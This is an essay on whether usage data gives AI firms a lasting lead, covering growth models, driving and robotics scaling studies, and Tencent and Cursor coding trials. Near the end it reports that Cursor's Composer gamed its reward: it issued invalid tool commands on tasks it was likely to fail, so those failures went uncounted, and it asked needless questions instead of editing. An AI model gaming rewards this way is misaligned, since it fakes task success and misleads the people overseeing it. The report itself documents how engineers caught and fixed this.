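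Failures need not become scarce as a system improves, because a better system can attempt harder problems. This point is central to Silver and Sutton's case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a strong system will soon learn all it can from any fixed source of data, while the data from its own experience keeps improving as the system does. They also want systems to learn from measured results, such as exam scores or energy use, because a system that learns only from human ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate.

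Their best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. With β = 0.2, that thousandfold increase would cut the error rate by three quarters. But AlphaProof did not need customers to generate these proofs, and a rival with enough computing power could use a proof checker in the same way. This kind of experience can greatly speed up automation without giving any advantage to the firm that deployed first.

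### Why it might not

The remaining cases tend to be rarer. Suppose a problem comes up once in every million tasks. A thousand AI agents that each handle 100 tasks a day will meet it about every ten days, while a million agents will meet it 100 times a day. The bigger fleet will learn to solve it much sooner, but it will learn little from the hundredth example that day. Patel makes a similar point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might well see nothing important that the others had missed. Patel suspects that the gains could follow a power law in the number of copies deployed, in which case the arithmetic of the illustrative model also applies to copies.

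Automation also removes the people who show the system what to do. A bot that handled every case alone would get none of the feedback that Airbnb's support agents gave, much as public question-and-answer sites lose material when people ask a chatbot instead. Silver and Sutton propose learning from results. This works well where results are quick and clear, as with a proof or code that either runs or doesn't, but less well for customer support, where outcomes are slow and ambiguous.

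Lessons from automating one task may not transfer to other tasks or workplaces. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that the next lab prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to train another model there, and then another for the next small task in the same lab, whereas a human assistant picks up all of these from a few remarks.

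Patel also disagrees on this point with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. Bricken argued in 2025 that even if AI progress stopped completely, data on white-collar tasks were valuable enough and easy enough to collect that companies would automate those tasks within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Nobody can test these predictions directly, since AI progress did not stop. The disagreement is about how well training on one task transfers to others. If a model can generalise from a few examples, automating the first jobs makes the rest easier to automate, but if each small task needs its own dataset, collecting data stays just as laborious.

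Patel's views on competition have also changed. In the December essay, Patel predicted that the first company to achieve continual learning would not see runaway gains, because other labs would copy the method, and noted that earlier supposed flywheels had done little to reduce competition. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel expects the returns to being ahead to accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. The two predictions can be reconciled, because a rival can copy a method without getting the experience the leader has gathered with it. Patel gives no measurements in the later essay, and continual learning was still in the future when it was written.

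### Forecasts based on task thresholds

Some of the best-known quantitative forecasts of automation leave out usage data. They assume that AI can take over a task once training compute passes a threshold specific to that task. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures training in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, after training with the equivalent of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36.

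In Davidson's framework, partial automation speeds up the rest. If AI automates half of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. Total research output then at least doubles, and with unlimited AI labour on the automated half it could rise about eightfold. Faster research brings better chips and algorithms, and a larger economy can spend more on training. With Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about twelve years if AI does not contribute and about five if it does. The median across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions was roughly three years.

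None of this speed-up comes from usage data. Davidson lists the omission of data and training environments as a limitation of the framework, and says that including them could make progress slower or faster, depending on how quickly people can produce them. Davidson also suggests a fuller framework with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more computation or with more and better data. Davidson's own forecast was somewhat slower than the simulations, partly because the simulations leave out the work of gathering data.

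Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, uses an explicit formula. If f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can already do, C is effective compute, C₀ is the level at which automation starts to spread and Δ is the number of tenfold increases from there to full automation, then over that range the share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C₀) / Δ.

With f₀ = 0.2, C₀ = 10^32 and Δ = 4, chosen to match Davidson's best guesses, each tenfold increase in effective compute in GATE adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can automate. The formula has no term for data. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make the forecasts too optimistic, especially for physical tasks, where data are expensive to gather, and names data requirements as a priority for future work. GATE also fixes the order in which AI takes over tasks, so economic incentives can change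 only when each task is automated.

### What a data term would change

Suppose, for illustration, that every hundredfold increase in relevant usage data cuts a task's threshold by a factor of ten. The order of automation can then change. A task with a threshold of 10^35 falls to 10^33 if developers get ten thousand times as much data on it, and AI will automate it before a task with a threshold of 10^34 that nobody records.

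The effect on speed is modest. As AI goes from performing 20% of tasks to 100%, the number of automated tasks rises fivefold. If relevant data rise fivefold as a result, and all of them help with the remaining tasks, the thresholds fall by a factor of about 2.2. In Davidson's simplest calculation, human investment alone increases effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, and AI takes eight years to go from 20% of tasks to 100%. The extra data would save about eight months of that.

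Data could also grow for other reasons. If data grew tenfold every year, thresholds would fall by half an order of magnitude a year, and the eight years would shrink to four. But the share of automated tasks would still rise by the same number of percentage points each year. The pace would keep rising only if data grew by a larger factor each year than the year before.

The hundredfold rule is probably least accurate for tasks with no data. The first few thousand examples might make it possible to automate such a task even if no realistic amount of compute would. A forecast based on compute alone would then predict automation too early if nobody deploys a system near that task, and might predict it too late if someone does.

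Deployment delays would also matter more if models learned mainly from use, because they would slow the technology itself as well as its effects. Davidson's framework leaves out the lag between developing an AI system and putting it to work. Patel gives the example of Anthropic, which used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned continually, a competitor with a slightly worse model could have spent those four months learning from customers.

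### An economy that learns task by task

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a growth model around the term that GATE lacks. Their economy consists of many tasks, and firms use either labour or capital for each, whichever is cheaper. Doing a task produces data about it, and the data make capital more productive at that task, with diminishing returns. Human work produces data as well, so workers train their own replacements. (In practice somebody has to record the work.)

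In the simplest version, data about one task are useless for every other task and the amount of capital is fixed. Automation then eventually reaches every task if s ≤ 1/η, where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and η measures the returns to data. If s is larger, automation can stay partial forever. A task's productivity rises as D^η, where D is the amount of data about it. A task with more data becomes cheaper, buyers switch to it, and its output and flow of new data rise relative to other automated tasks as D^(ηs). When ηs exceeds 1, the lead of tasks with a lot of data keeps growing. The threshold is the same as in the illustrative model, but here a strong loop in some tasks can prevent automation from reaching the others.

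With η = 0.5, for example, the dividing line is s = 2. Hospitals can't make up for a shortage of nurses by doing more billing, so s is low there, and demand for nursing keeps generating data about nursing. If customers would accept more of what machines already do well in place of other tasks, s is high and those other tasks remain neglected.

Even when automation eventually becomes complete, its last stage is slow. Farboodi and colleagues prove that with fixed capital, the share of tasks done by people falls as a power law in time, although the early stages can be rapid. If the share were proportional to one over time, it might be 20% after five years, 10% after ten, 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. People keep the remaining tasks because their labor is still cheaper than using machines, even though machines could do the work.

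Transfer between tasks changes the long-run result. If data from any task can help any other through some chain of related tasks, automation eventually reaches every task, whatever the values of s and η. Better data on one task increases its output, which generates more data that helps the next task in the chain. But this process can take a long time when a core of closely related tasks shares data freely and little of that data is useful outside the core. Machines then take over the core quickly while people keep doing most other work. Stronger links within the core can delay automation of other tasks, because they make it more profitable to keep investing in the core.

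Firms in this economy also collect the wrong mix of data, because none considers how its choices affect the data available to everyone later. When tasks are hard to substitute, a planner would initially put more capital into the tasks with the least data, to remove the bottlenecks sooner.

Growth becomes explosive only when the economy can reinvest its output in more capital. Output then approaches infinity in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. This result assumes that data never goes out of date, which is a strong assumption in areas like fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* (2021) describes a less optimistic possibility, in which past use of data reduces the benefit of using more, so the amount each person supplies may first accelerate and then decline. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic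 Growth* (2025), where deployed robots send training data back to AI models, automation speeds up, but progress also creates new tasks, which leaves more to automate.

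## Data-scaling experiments: how much improvement more data buy

The growth models' results depended heavily on β, the exponent that describes how quickly errors fall as data accumulate. Researchers can measure β by training the same model on increasing amounts of data, and several groups have done so for cars and robot hands.

### How the experiments work

In the cleanest design, researchers build nested datasets, so that the 32-hour set contains everything in the 16-hour set, the 64-hour set contains everything in the 32-hour set, and so on. They train the same model on each set, test every version on the same held-out recordings, and fit a curve to the errors:

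e = aD^(−β) + f

Here e is the error, D is the amount of data, a sets the scale, and f is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If f is zero, the formula is a pure power law, and every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage.

An error floor can arise because other road users are partly unpredictable, the camera doesn't capture what matters, or the model is too small to learn from more examples. Better cameras and bigger models can lower the floor, but more data of the same kind cannot.

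*Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical learning curve as a power law between two flat stretches, much like Hagiu and Wright's S-shaped curve. Researchers who stop collecting data in the power-law stretch can easily conclude that error will keep falling, which makes a first mover's lead look more durable than it is.

### Scaling data and models together

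The largest of the driving studies, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. It used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. The models receive five seconds of traffic history and predict the movements of eight road users over the next eleven seconds. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using seven amounts of computation. For a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model can be trained on fewer examples, so they looked for the best balance between model size and the number of examples.

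The best number of examples grew as compute^0.44 and the best model size as compute^0.63. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 2.8 times as much data and a model about 4.3 times as large. By the same formula, a company with ten times as much data needs roughly 190 times the compute to use it in the best proportion (100 to 430 times, given the margin of error on the exponent). A large store of driving logs is therefore worth much less to a company that can't afford the compute to train on it.

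Prediction error fell steadily as compute increased, and a power law with a floor fitted the results much better than one without. The researchers can't tell whether this floor is close to the true unpredictability of traffic. They suspect it comes mainly from the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between training examples, and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models.

The researchers also adapted the models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and failures fell as compute grew. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so some failures may have been acceptable driving in a different style. The researchers warn that the range of compute was too narrow to establish a law. Waymo's summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, presents the result more boldly,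 as a sign that more data and compute can improve driving in the real world. That is plausible, but the test took place in simulation. Data, model size and compute also grew together, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data.

Every mile in the study came from safety drivers demonstrating how to drive. The researchers excluded all miles that the software drove, even partly, so the study does not test the data flywheel. A well-funded rival could hire people to produce the same kind of data. A thousand drivers working 40-hour weeks would log 447,000 hours in about eleven weeks. Waymo filtered its recordings, however, so a rival would need to record more than that to end up with as much data.

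In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out the path of the Waymo car, and tested how well they predicted that car. Ten miles of observing others were worth two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving as training data. A driverless fleet could therefore learn from the human drivers around it, even on trips where it learns nothing from its own driving. A competitor could do the same with sensors on ordinary vehicles. But all the observations came from Waymo cars, and recordings from other vehicles might be less useful.

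At Cruise, another robotaxi developer, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 120 million driving segments for *DriveGPT*. Prediction loss followed a pure power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of β = 0.102 and no visible floor. The team estimated that cutting its best loss by 10% would take 350 million more examples, and cutting it by 20% would take 1.4 billion more. At that exponent, halving the loss takes almost 900 times as much data.

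Other measures from the same study improved far more. When the team increased the data from 2.2 million to 120 million examples, the share of planned paths that left the road or overlapped with another road user fell by about 80%, although the fitted curve implies that the loss fell by only a third. Planned collisions fell by 73% as the data first grew nearly tenfold, then by 27% from that lower level as the data grew nearly sixfold more. A driving system therefore has no single β, and a company can make its data look more or less valuable by choosing which error to report.

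### Diminishing returns

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, comes closest to the ideal design. It uses ten nested datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours, with recordings from more than ten countries and test drives from separate areas. The model takes a camera image and the car's current motion and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The main measure is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of the three seconds.

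| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 4,096 hours | Error at 8,192 hours | Reduction | Hours a larger model needed to match the 8,192-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | 2.6% | about 3,000 |
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 2.5% | 2,970 |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 2.5% | 1,815 |
| Turns | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 3.5% | 2,597 |

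Over the whole range, lane keeping improved the most and lane changes the least, relative to where each started. The last doubling of the data improved none of them by more than 4%. The researchers estimate that a further 1% improvement overall would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000, which is 33 times the 8,192 hours they had. The fitted curve levels off at an error only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so on this estimate no amount of extra driving data would improve the model by 10%.

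Even these forecasts are probably too optimistic. When the team fitted the curve to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reduce the error to 0.912 metres, but reaching that error took 8,192 hours.

A larger image-processing network needed 63% less data to match the smaller model's best overall result (last column). A follower with a better model can therefore make up for a leader's head start of almost three to one in data. The leader can adopt the same network too, unless the follower keeps it secret.

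### What a tenfold lead is worth

NVIDIA's results also show how much predictions depend on the estimated floor. Using only the five smallest datasets, up to 256 hours, the researchers' fitting method gave a floor of zero and a β of 0.127. Using eight datasets, up to 2,048 hours, it gave a floor of 0.81 metres. At 8,192 hours, the first curve would have predicted an error of 0.69 metres and the second 0.89 metres. The team measured 0.912 metres.

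Suppose a leader has ten times as much data as a follower and both train the same model. The table compares the early fit, which has no error floor, with the fit on all ten datasets, which has β = 0.396 and a floor at 54% of the 16-hour error.

| Follower's data | Leader's data | Leader's error is lower by (no floor) | Leader's error is lower by (with floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 800 hours | 25% | 18% |
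| 800 hours | 8,000 hours | 25% | 9% |
| 8,000 hours | 80,000 hours | 25% | 4% |

If error has no floor, a tenfold lead in data lowers the leader's error relative to its rival's by the same percentage however large both firms grow. Cruise's exponent, which comes without a floor, implies a lasting 21% reduction. If there is a floor, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks as both firms grow, even if it still has ten times the data. The exponent of 0.396 applies only to the error above the floor, so applying it to the total error would wrongly imply that the leader's error is 60% lower.

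A follower usually doesn't need to match the leader. To come within 5% of a leader with 8,000 hours of data, it needs about 5,500 hours if there is no floor, but only about 1,900 if there is. The floor plays the same role as the maximum learning value in Hagiu and Wright's model.

This calculation could still understate the leader's advantage. Cruise's results suggest that collisions can fall much faster than average error, and the last few mistakes may matter most, as in Hagiu and Wright's driver-assistance example.

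### Robots that learn from people

Robot developers can gather data before they have many robots at work by recording people. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, showing people handling objects in homes, shops and workshops. The model learned to predict wrist and finger movements. They then fine-tuned each version on a small number of robot demonstrations and tested it on a real robot.

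The error in predicting hand movements followed a logarithmic curve almost perfectly:

e = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

with D in thousands of hours. (The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000.) Each doubling subtracts about 0.002, so the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range. Unlike a power law, this line would reach zero, at about 3 million hours, so it has to bend somewhere. On five difficult tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, the robot's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. The researchers saw no sign of levelling off.

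A second nested experiment supports the same conclusion. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compares models trained with 0, 1,958, 3,915, 5,873 and 7,831 hours of human recordings, using the same robot data and number of training steps. Success on four real-world tasks rose with each increase in human data, although the first quarter of the data brought substantial gains.

The start-up Generalist AI works on a much larger scale. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes 270,000 hours of recordings, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The company fits the error after fine-tuning with a power law that has no floor. Its models with about a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. The company found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than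 the volume.

By April 2026 Generalist AI had half a million hours of training data and a new model, GEN-1, which succeeded 99% of the time on selected tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0. The company also credits better algorithms and more computing power, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone. It still shows how suddenly a product can become useful, since a robot good only for demonstrations when it fails a third of the time may be worth buying once it fails 1% of the time. Generalist AI says GEN-1 has not reached 99% on some other tasks.

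All these curves warrant some caution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that controlled studies remain rare and that researchers usually estimate a robot's success rate from tens or hundreds of trials, which leaves a lot of room for error in any fitted exponent.

For a first mover, the source of the data matters more than the exact shape of the curve. The human recordings in these experiments were made without deploying robots to customers. Generalist AI trained GEN-1's base model without any robot data, using cheap devices that people wear while they work, and then needed about an hour of robot data for each task. A latecomer with enough money can hand out wearable devices too. At the pace Generalist AI reported in 2025, recording as many hours as the *EgoScale* dataset contains would take about two weeks. Steep learning curves in robotics are therefore promising for automation,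 but they don't yet give companies much reason to deploy first.

### Why old data lose value

Older data are less useful for products that depend on what people currently want or talk about, but data-scaling experiments normally count every hour of data equally, regardless of when it was recorded. Valavi and colleagues tested the effect of age by training a small language model to predict the next word in old Reddit posts. They then tested it on new posts and calculated how much new text would have produced the same error. After seven years, 100 megabytes of text was about as useful as 50 megabytes of current text.

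They also prove that, once the world has changed, even an unlimited amount of old data is worth only a limited amount of new data. A model trained on unlimited text from 2012 would learn perfectly how people wrote then, but more of that text couldn't correct the mistakes caused by changes since. Ageing therefore sets another floor on the error rate, which rises as the data get older. Mixing old records with new ones can even make a model less accurate, so the researchers suggest that a firm keep everything while it is small and discard old data as its flow of new data grows.

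Data age faster on some subjects than on others. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, estimated a half-life for data from each of several Reddit forums. The last column below adds a rough calculation based on their decay rates. It assumes that a leader has collected data for ten years and a follower for two, at the same constant rate, so the leader has five times as much data before ageing is taken into account.

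| Forum | Half-life of the data | Leader's effective data, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| World news | 3.0 years | 2.4 |
| Politics | 4.6 years | 3.0 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 years | 3.7 |
| Technology | 12.8 years | 4.1 |
| History | over 100 years | 4.9 |

In world news, the leader's effective stock can never exceed about 4.3 years' worth of fresh data, however long it has been collecting. The table also overstates the leader's advantage, because a constant half-life ignores the proof that accumulating old data eventually stops helping. Decay isn't always smooth, either. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015 and were least valuable in February 2016, as the American presidential election approached.

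As data age, a firm loses the advantage of having started earlier, but not the advantage of having more customers. A firm with ten times as many users as its rival collects ten times as much new data every year, and both firms' older records lose value at the same rate. In a fast-changing field, an early leader therefore stays ahead only if it keeps its customers. Ageing also makes the records of customers who have left less useful, which weakens one advantage of data flywheels over network effects.

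These half-lives come from one small model and one website, so they shouldn't be applied directly to other products. Driving data may well stay useful longer, since pedestrians cross the road much as they did ten years ago, though recordings from old cameras may work poorly for a new car.

### Hard cases and finished tasks

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better driving. NVIDIA's researchers had their models drive a simulated car in two highway scenarios with very little traffic, where the main challenge was to stay in lane. The average distance before the car left the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, although prediction error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images increased the distance further.

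Failures in Waymo's simulations kept falling with scale, a result that is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's because the studies differ in many ways. Waymo's models received a list of nearby objects and their recent movements, while NVIDIA's used images and had no record of the past. Waymo also used a wide variety of scenarios and increased model size along with data.

Naumann and colleagues partly attribute the plateau to the recordings themselves. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Once the software makes a small mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation and makes a bigger mistake. One remedy is to collect the near-failures, work out the right recovery for each, and train on those. A deployed system produces this sort of data, which is rare even in thousands of hours of good human driving. The scaling curves may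 therefore underestimate how much a fleet could improve by training on its own mistakes.

These experiments may also underestimate the value of choosing data well. When NVIDIA doubled its dataset from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, it added only about 120 hours of lane changes. A firm that could pick out lane changes from a large fleet's driving, as Karpathy described at Tesla, could perhaps get the same improvement from far less data. NVIDIA did not examine which recordings were most informative, and it excluded unusual and dangerous situations.

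But these experiments could also overstate the value of fleet data, because an hour from a fleet that already drives well could be worth less than an hour of the human demonstrations they used. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that robot scaling laws mostly describe improvement before deployment, and do not directly describe a working robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills. A curve made from randomly chosen hours can't show how much a fleet's ten-millionth hour is worth.

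The amount of data needed also depends on how much precision the task requires. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to insert a peg into a hole. With a clearance of 10 millimetres, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with an exponent of 0.72, so halving it took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 millimetres the exponent was only 0.19, and halving the failure rate took about 38 times as many. The fitted curve implies that no number of demonstrations would make this system reliable at clearances below 2.35 millimetres.

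The average error in the arm's movements did not reliably predict whether the peg went in, so the researchers counted successes instead. In *EgoScale*, lower prediction error did correlate with better scores on the real robot, which suggests that developers have to check the relationship for each kind of task.

Changing the equipment or the demonstrations shifted the precision limit substantially. The limit rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the arm's wrist. It fell to 1.27 millimetres when the researchers replaced a cautious demonstrator, which hesitated and realigned the peg at the hole, with one that pushed the peg straight in. The second demonstrator failed about half the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres, but the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier to imitate than the cautious demonstrations. A firm that kept recording the cautious demonstrator could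 have collected data for years without automating the more precise job.

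## Trials on live products: coding assistants and customer service

Programmers who use a coding assistant produce demonstrations as a by-product of their work. If the assistant suggests a faulty line, they fix it so the program will run, and the corrected line shows what the assistant should have suggested. Support agents and fraud analysts correct their software's output in much the same way. Several companies have trained models on such corrections and measured the effect on people using the product for real work.

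Companies measure such effects in two ways. A before-and-after comparison sets a product's results after a change against its earlier results, but anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the screen layout or the kind of work people were doing, can distort the comparison. In an A/B test, the company runs the old and new versions at once and assigns users or requests to them at random, so a clear difference almost certainly comes from the new version. Because both methods compare a product with another version of itself, they can show that usage data help the company that has them, but not that a rival would fail to get enough data.

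### Learning from the code that people keep

The most detailed account of a coding assistant comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained CodeBuddy's code-completion model, which suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. More than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud used it every day, each triggering an average of 273 requests.

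Each request captures the code before and after the cursor. The system uses these two blocks as fixed markers and tracks the code between them as the programmer accepts the suggestion, edits it, or types something else. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the surrounding blocks, the system treats the code then between them as the correct completion, so programmers don't have to rate suggestions.

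Suppose the assistant suggests `price * quantity` and the programmer changes it to `price * quantity * (1 - discount)`. The model then trains to imitate the version with the discount. It doesn't train on the steps in between, or on the fact that its suggestion was wrong.

The raw records need a lot of cleaning. A programmer may write twenty lines before leaving the gap, where a one-line suggestion would have been useful. A larger language model cuts the text down to the piece the programmer needed at that moment, short enough to check in a few seconds. A further check removes contradictory examples, such as those in which the context shows that no code should be suggested but the record contains code. Other filters remove broken syntax, passwords, malicious code and personal information.

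The team also changed the mix of examples. It cut back very short completions, such as closing brackets, because the model already handled them well, and added more medium-length blocks, where it found most of the model's weaknesses. For every ten examples with code, it included one where the correct output was no suggestion. With a larger share of these, the model made too few suggestions. Much of the raw data was therefore uninformative, and much of the work was selecting the useful examples.

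Dong and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on a large amount of ordinary code. They then used a fixed set of 50,000 cleaned examples for their main experiments.

| Users | Measure | Without usage data | With usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud developers | Acceptance rate | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud developers | Share of code written by AI | 35.2% | 38.3% |
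| Outside users | Acceptance rate | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Outside users | Share of code written by AI | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The improvement inside Tencent took five months. Among outside users, the acceptance rate rose in every programming language the team examined, including from 24.8% to 41.8% in Python.

### What the acceptance rate leaves out

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer, easier suggestions. Dividing the AI's share of the code by the acceptance rate gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. If accepted and rejected suggestions are about the same length, the result is the number of suggested characters that developers saw for each character of finished code. It fell from 1.37 to 1.07 inside Tencent and from 1.44 to 1.08 among outside users.

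On this estimate, developers had to look at about a quarter less suggested code and used slightly more of it. This is an improvement, since reading bad suggestions wastes time, but it differs from the one the acceptance rate seems to show. It is also what one would expect from training a model to keep its suggestions short and sometimes make none. Neither measure shows whether developers finished their work sooner.

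The five-month result is also a before-and-after comparison, and the team was refining the extraction, rewriting, filters and mix of examples throughout. The comparison among outside users is better because it sets two named models side by side, although Dong and colleagues do not say whether they assigned users at random.

I would expect a skeptic to ask for one more comparison: the same pipeline applied to code that didn't come from usage.

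The team could have hidden random pieces of ordinary public code, cut them to sensible lengths with the same larger model, and added the same share of silent examples. This data might well have produced some of the gain too. Airbnb made this kind of comparison for customer support, and its offline procedure produced about 60% of the gain in helpfulness.

### Tencent's "strategic moat"

Dong and colleagues argue that as basic models become more alike, the advantage will go to whoever captures the rare, private cases that arise only once a product is deployed. In their account, a better model attracts more users, who supply more of these cases, and this cycle becomes "the primary barrier to entry for competitors".

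Tencent's own figures give this claim little support. The product's 10,000 users made about 273 requests each per day, or 2.7 million in total. Filtering discards an unknown share of these, but even if only one request in a hundred yielded a usable example, Tencent could have collected the 50,000 examples in its main training set in under two days. The set stayed the same size while the results improved over five months. The gain came from better processing, which a rival with good engineers could reproduce, particularly now that Tencent has published a description of it.

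The team tested the effect of more data only offline and only for Python. It trained models on between 30,000 and 200,000 examples and scored them by how closely their output overlapped with reference code. Scores rose with the amount of data and showed no plateau, apart from some outliers that Dong and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They take this as proof that the product can keep improving as interactions accumulate. But the range covers less than a sevenfold increase, and NVIDIA's driving results also seemed to have no floor until the researchers added more data. A live test would be more convincing. Tencent could give some users a model trained on 50,000 examples and others one trained on five million, then compare how many suggestions each group accepts.

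The pipeline also gives less weight to edits to which the model assigns very low probability, because these are often odd habits or large pasted blocks, and it cuts back extremely long completions. Both choices are sensible, but they probably discard some of the rare cases, such as unusual business logic, that are supposed to protect Tencent.

The results among outside users are good evidence of across-user learning, since data from one group improved the product for people with different projects and coding styles. But the data came from developers at Tencent Cloud, so Tencent didn't need outside customers to collect them. Any large software company employs programmers and could train on their corrections before selling any subscriptions. The improvement for outside users also suggests that the model mainly learned general lessons, such as how much code to suggest at once, rather than rules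 specific to one business.

The argument is stronger for unpublished knowledge. Most working code and most of the reasoning behind it stay inside companies, so a model can't learn them from the public web. Access to this knowledge could become a lasting advantage if what is learned at one company helps with work at another, which the trial did not examine. There is also a limit to what a model can learn from users, because programmers sometimes keep a quick workaround that is good enough for now. Dong and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as the model improves.

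### Updating a model every five hours

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains a model using signs of whether users seem satisfied with what the model did, whereas Tencent needs to know the right answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well.

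Cursor's model, Composer, is an agent that can edit several files and run commands to complete a task. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with it, and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests whether the new version has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

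Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments rather than on live use. A simulation can reproduce a computer very accurately, but not the person who gives the instructions, changes their mind and judges the result. Training on live use avoids this problem. Cursor had already used the method for Tab, its code-completion feature. Jackson and colleagues call the method highly effective for Tab but give no figures.

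In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up message 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits had survived before, about 82% would survive afterwards. These gains are modest but worth having in a product that people use all day. The post does not give the underlying rates. It also omits the number of updates behind the gains, so readers cannot tell whether they took a day or several months.

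Composer also learned to get high rewards without doing the work well. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results. In another case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. If Cursor had not corrected this, the model would have edited less and less.

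Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed in live use, because real users complain, whereas a simulation just records a higher score. That is probably true of tricks that annoy people quickly. But they discovered that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it made edits, and then changed the reward, so the loop still needed engineers to watch it.

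Cursor's method makes data from current users more valuable than a large archive of past interactions. Training works best on data from the same version of the model that is being updated, which is one reason for the short cycle. Last year's interactions are therefore much less useful. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch. As a result, a company gains an advantage from having many users today, not from having started early.

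The cycle may slow down as the agent takes over more of the work. Most interactions are still short, and users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time, which means fewer reactions, though each will be clearer because the user is judging finished work. Self-acceleration would then require each reaction to provide enough extra information to make up for the smaller number of reactions. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would add within-user learning.

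### How much of Cursor's progress came from users

Cursor's larger reported gains came from training in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, says the company started with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Cursor trained the model further on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning in environments that imitate Cursor sessions. This reinforcement learning rewarded correct, concise and well-written code and penalized habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished.

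The results below come from Cursor's own tests. Where a model's maker reported a different score, that score is in brackets. CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual consists mainly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks on the command line.

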